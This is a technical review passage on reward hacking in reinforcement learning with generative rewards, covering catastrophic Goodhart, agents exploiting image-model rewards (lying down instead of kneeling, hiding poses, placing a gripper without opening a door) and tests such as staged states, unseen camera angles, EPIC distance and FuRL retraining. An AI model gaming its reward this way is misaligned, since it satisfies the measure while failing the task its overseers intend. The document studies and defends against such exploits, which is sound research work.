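If the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs one. It takes a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

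$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

With $c=10$, two made-up distributions show the difference.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL cost if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no penalty by exploiting the reward more rarely but more extremely. The rest of the time it behaves like the starting policy, so if true utility isn't heavy-tailed, it ends up no better than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

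Kwa and colleagues prove the theorem for policies when actions have deterministic results and the return depends only on the final state, as when a language model finishes a text. An agent's return adds up rewards over a whole episode, so the result doesn't carry over directly unless the state also records what came before. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. By contrast, if error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without bound.

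Generative rewards for agents are probably not heavy-tailed. The log-probability of a prompt can't exceed 0, a cosine can't exceed 1, and TADPoLe's symlog turns a tail like $t^{-3}$ into an exponential one. Nobody seems to have measured the tails for a frozen image generator. Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense, and using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence while raising the reward by less than 0.03.

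The assumption that error is independent of utility is the more doubtful one. Kwa and colleagues note that real reward errors seem to violate it, and they give an example in which light tails don't help. True utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of utility. About one run in 800 scores above 6 (utility plus error) through mediocre utility and a large positive error, while only about one in a billion does so through utility alone. Camera tricks and hidden poses may well be errors of this kind, since the half-hidden humanoid gains from the picture's simplicity exactly when it isn't walking properly in view.

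## Detecting exploits and repairing the reward

Reward curves look much the same whether an agent has found an exploit or is learning the task. If a humanoid being trained to kneel discovers that lying down scores higher, its reward rises, just as it would if its kneeling had improved. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs information that the reward doesn't contain, and each test can detect only the failures that show up in the information it adds.

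### Plotting two curves

For standing and walking, a researcher can plot the ground-truth return from the hand-written reward beside the generative reward and look for where the two diverge during training. In Luo and colleagues' plots, they rose together for both the walking dog and the humanoid.

Such a plot can miss an exploit that begins late in training. An agent that goes from lying on the ground to taking steps improves on both measures, which can produce a strong overall correlation even if the two diverge in the last few hundred episodes. A separate correlation for the last tenth of training would be more informative.

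Most prompts have no hand-written reward to compare against, but the generative reward can be tested on a recording of the correct behaviour instead. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored an expert robot arm pressing a button from above, using cosine similarity from LIV, a CLIP-type model finetuned on robot videos. The score followed the expert's progress only loosely. Luo and colleagues could have run the same check on walking, since they had agents trained on the hand-written reward. If those agents outscored the TADPoLe agents on the generative reward, the TADPoLe agents' weaker walking would be due to the search, not the reward.

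### People, second models and unseen cameras

Human judges notice odd postures that nobody thought to measure, as the viewers of TADPoLe's videos did. Rocamonde and colleagues consider independent monitoring crucial for anyone who uses such rewards in practice. But judges who watch from the same camera view as the reward model can miss the same things.

A second reward model, never used in training, can expose errors specific to the first. If a humanoid's diffusion reward keeps rising while its CLIP score falls, the agent has probably found such an error. The check misses errors that both models share, and Stable Diffusion and CLIP may share some because both learned from captioned internet pictures. The check also loses its value once a researcher uses the second score to choose between runs, because that choice favours behaviour that both models wrongly score highly.

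Scoring the agent from a camera angle not used in training reveals tricks that depend on depth or on hiding part of the body. The test is easy to run because the simulator can replay the same states from the new angle. It needs a baseline because correct behaviour may also score lower from the side. Suppose the trained agent scores 0.7 from the front and 0.3 from the side, while a kneel posed by hand scores 0.6 and 0.5. The agent's score drops by 0.4 and the hand-posed kneel's by only 0.1, and the larger drop suggests an exploit.

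### Staged states that should score low

A researcher can also build the suspected exploit by hand and score it before any training. The reward in *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work, although it is used to train a video generator, not an agent. The generator produces first-person videos of someone carrying out an instruction, such as pouring coffee. Vision-language models grade each video on whether the final state matches the goal, the scene stays consistent, events follow each other plausibly, and the picture is clear.

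An obvious cheat would be a still video that shows the finished task from start to end. The goal grade depends on the final state, so such a video could match the goal very well, and the other three grades would have to lower its total. A researcher could check this by making the video and comparing its total with those of generated videos for the same instruction. Training moves the generator towards videos that score above the average for their instruction and away from those below it, so even a cheat with a low total could be reinforced if the other videos scored lower.

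The same approach would suit a frozen generative reward, since a simulator lets a researcher put the body and objects anywhere.

| Prompt | Staged state | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| a person walking | humanoid held in mid-stride | reward for standing still |
| a person kneeling | humanoid on its back, shins towards the camera | reward for legs that fill the picture |
| picking up a puck | gripper hovering between the camera and the puck | no sense of depth |
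| watering the plants | close-up of leaves, no water | reward for texture |
| any prompt, with a naturalness term added | empty lawn | reward for simple pictures |

Each staged state needs a correct counterpart for comparison. With TADPoLe's reward, the program should score both states with the same few hundred noise draws, so that chance differences in the noise don't favor either one. No one seems to have published such scores for TADPoLe.

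Staging covers only exploits that someone has imagined. Researchers can extend the set by adding the final states of every failed training run, including runs with other prompts.

### EPIC distance

All of these tests look at particular behaviours. *EPIC distance*, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The method first adjusts both rewards to remove differences that can't change which policy is best, such as a bonus for approaching the goal that the agent pays back when it moves away. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of states and actions:

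$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree perfectly, 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The calculation is easy when the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, as with a CLIP reward for kneeling. The adjustment then only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. Rocamonde and colleagues had one of the authors label images as kneeling or not kneeling, and treated the labels as a true reward of 1 or 0. In that case

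$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{kneeling}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and each $\bar r$ is the average CLIP reward in one group. The distance therefore measures how well CLIP separates kneeling from everything else in the sample.

An optimiser, however, searches for the highest-scoring state regardless of the averages. Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 states, half of them proper kneels. The kneels score 0.6 on average and the other states 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The correlation is 0.97 and the distance 0.12, both excellent. Adding one contorted state that scores 0.9 raises the distance by only about 0.001, but an agent that can reach and hold that state would choose it over every kneel in the sample. If the sample doesn't include the contorted state, the distance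 doesn't change at all.

The choice of sample therefore matters a lot. Rocamonde and colleagues took their images from successive stages of the training run with the highest CLIP reward, using the largest CLIP model. This is better than sampling random poses, because the images include states that an optimiser reached. But the run optimised the largest model's reward, and a smaller model may have exploits that never appear in the images.

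In Rocamonde and colleagues' results, the distance predicts success only loosely. It improved smoothly as the CLIP models grew, but only the largest model could be used to train the humanoid to kneel. They say it is difficult to predict the model size at which training will start to succeed. A more direct check for exploits would be to have a person review the highest-scoring 1% of the states that trained agents visit and count how many the person accepts.

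### The success signal that did better alone

The most telling comparison in the TADPoLe paper is with agents trained without the generative reward. In the Meta-World experiments, every agent received a plain success signal, and some also received either TADPoLe's reward or a CLIP reward, with ten runs per task.

| Task | Success signal only | Plus TADPoLe | Plus CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 0% | 40% | 0% |
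| Close door | 99.7% | 100% | 79.7% |
| Open drawer | 74.7% | 45.3% | 10% |
| Close drawer | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 94.3% | 74% | 9.7% |
| Close window | 93% | 30% | 0% |
| Push mug | 46.3% | 18.6% | 4% |
| Press button | 86.7% | 73% | 30% |
| Push football into net | 12.7% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Pull lever | 0% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Insert peg; place on shelf | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over 12 tasks** | **50.6%** | **42.2%** | **20.8%** |

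Adding TADPoLe's reward to the success signal lowered the average by 8.4 points, and adding CLIP's lowered it by almost 30. Much of TADPoLe's drop comes from a single task, closing the window. Without that task, the averages would be 46.7% for the success signal alone and 43.3% for the combination. But the drop on that task is too large to be chance, and four other tasks also got worse.

Luo and colleagues emphasise the door-opening task, in which only agents with TADPoLe's reward ever succeeded. The reported mean and standard deviation fit four TADPoLe runs that always succeeded and six that never did. If the reward made no difference and four of the twenty runs, ten with TADPoLe and ten without, were going to succeed anyway, all four would be in the TADPoLe group about 4% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if the door had been the only task, but it was one of twelve. Also,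 agents with only a success signal opened the door half the time in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different learning algorithm and a million steps instead of 700,000.

A misleading reward or a harder learning problem could explain the losses. If the reward were misleading, the agent would earn more by failing than by succeeding. This is unlikely because the success signal is worth 2, while TADPoLe's reward is usually between 0 and 1. If the program gives the success signal at every step in which the window is closed, such a step earns more than a step with the window open.

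The results for closing the window also look like an exploration failure. They are consistent with three runs that always succeeded and seven that never did, as one would expect if some agents happened to find out how to succeed and the others settled on another behavior first. The generative reward may still have caused them to settle there. An agent that receives 0.6 per step for holding its gripper near the window has less incentive to try the movements that would close it.

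Fu and colleagues' comparison on ten Meta-World tasks comes close to separating these explanations. They used the LIV reward, so the evidence is indirect.

| Reward and training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success signal only | 37% |
| Plus LIV reward | 28% |
| Plus LIV reward passed through random networks | 24% |
| Plus LIV reward, with help exploring | 54% |

The reward in the third row passes LIV's encodings of the text and image through two small networks with random, fixed weights, which probably destroys much of their meaning. This scrambled reward did only 4 points worse than the real one, a gap that two of the fifty runs could produce. Most of the harm may therefore come from adding any dense reward unrelated to progress, rather than from a specific error in interpreting the prompt. But a scrambled reward also has a highest-scoring image, so it too can draw an agent away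 from the task.

The last row is stronger evidence for an exploration failure. The LIV reward was the same as in the second row, but another agent, trained only on the success signal, took turns controlling the arm, and success nearly doubled. If the total reward had favoured failure, finding success more often would have helped much less.

A researcher could test whether TADPoLe's seven failed window runs were exploits by comparing their total reward with that of the three successful runs. If the failures earned more, they were exploits.

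### Retraining on the agent's own successes

Fu and colleagues' full repair, FuRL, combines this shared control with a reward that changes during training. The LIV model stays frozen, but two small networks on top of it learn from the agent's own attempts. For an image $o^+$ from a successful attempt and an image $o^-$ from a failed one, they minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\big)$$

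The loss is zero once the successful image scores higher by at least the margin $\delta$. A similar loss makes later images in a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. Before the first success, FuRL can use a picture of the goal to rank failed attempts.

This raised the average success rate to 76%, or 70% without the goal picture. Exploration alone raised it from 28% to 54%, so the retrained reward accounts for a little under half of the total gain. The benefit was smaller when the goal's position changed between attempts. In that setting, the success rate was 64.6% for FuRL, 57.4% for shared control with the original reward, and 49.8% for the success signal alone.

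In principle, the method is well suited to countering exploits. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples with the original reward, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. FuRL adds the images from such an attempt to the failures and trains the small networks to give them lower scores.

FuRL needs no demonstrations, but it needs a success signal, which a prompt like "a person in lotus position" doesn't have. Its training labels are also crude, because every image from a failed attempt counts as a failure, even if many of the steps were good. The success rate remained at 0% for peg insertion and pick-and-place, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the several steps those tasks require.

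### Rewards for failures and missed successes

A reward model gives a *false positive* when it rewards a state that fails the task, and a *false negative* when it fails to reward a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two by training agents with artificial reward models that made one kind of error or the other. The agents' final scores fell further with false positives, probably because an agent can return to a false positive repeatedly, whereas a missed success only slows it down.

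The paper also found that, when success signals were rare, rewards from vision-language models with no error handling did worse than rewards for exploration. It traces some false positives to negation, which these models handle poorly. Given a prompt such as "a person standing without raising their arms", a model might therefore reward raised arms. The paper's repair, BIMI, significantly reduced the share of false positives.

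These results suggest making the reward stricter, even if it then misses some successes. The simplest way is to give a reward of 1 when the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This leaves the generator frozen and needs no demonstrations, only a few correct poses to set the threshold.

However, a threshold can't exclude a true exploit. An exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, so any threshold low enough to accept a proper kneel also accepts the exploit. The threshold does remove the extra reward for the exploit. Both behaviours then earn the same reward, and the agent will probably learn whichever it finds first.

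### Imagining the behaviour first

TeViR rewards the agent for matching a generated sequence of images. The sampler draws typical videos rather than the highest-scoring ones, so the agent isn't rewarded for finding whichever images score highest under the generator. The agent can still exploit the comparison between its own images and the generated ones.

Chen and colleagues guard against one such exploit, jumping straight to the end of the image sequence. The agent has to come close enough to one image before the next one counts towards its progress. This should discourage a gripper from going directly to its final position beside a closed door. But the formula also adds a bonus of 1 whenever the current view resembles the last image closely enough, even if the agent has skipped earlier steps. This bonus is more than an agent can receive in one step for its place in the sequence. If the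 door takes up little of the picture, a gripper in the right place might receive it.

The TeViR paper reports a small staged test on a real robot with three attempts at opening a drawer. In one the arm barely moved, in another it failed to grasp the handle, and in the third it succeeded. TeViR's total rewards correctly distinguished the success from the failed grasp, but three chosen attempts can't show how reliable the reward would be after two million steps of optimisation.

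In simulation, TeViR outperformed three other video- and language-based rewards when none of the agents received a success signal. Without that signal, TeViR was less stable than with it and didn't always reach 100% success. Chen and colleagues attribute this to agents sometimes settling for behaviour that only approximated the generated video. TeViR does need demonstrations, because its video model trains on 30 expert videos per task from each camera before it is frozen and the agent starts learning.

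UniPi, an earlier method, goes further and removes the reward. It generates a video of the task, and a second network infers which actions would lead from each frame to the next. The agent therefore has no reward to exploit, but it depends heavily on the video being right. Chen and colleagues tested this dependence by inserting irrelevant or misplaced images into the generated videos.

| Share of wrong images | UniPi, press handle | UniPi, close window | TeViR, press handle | TeViR, close window |
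|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| 12.5% | 40% | 10% | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

TeViR coped better because its agent could learn by trial and error how to get past a bad image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UniPi, which had to carry out its whole plan without checking the results along the way. According to Luo and colleagues, UniPi also needs a video model trained on the target environment, so it can't use a generator trained only on internet data either.
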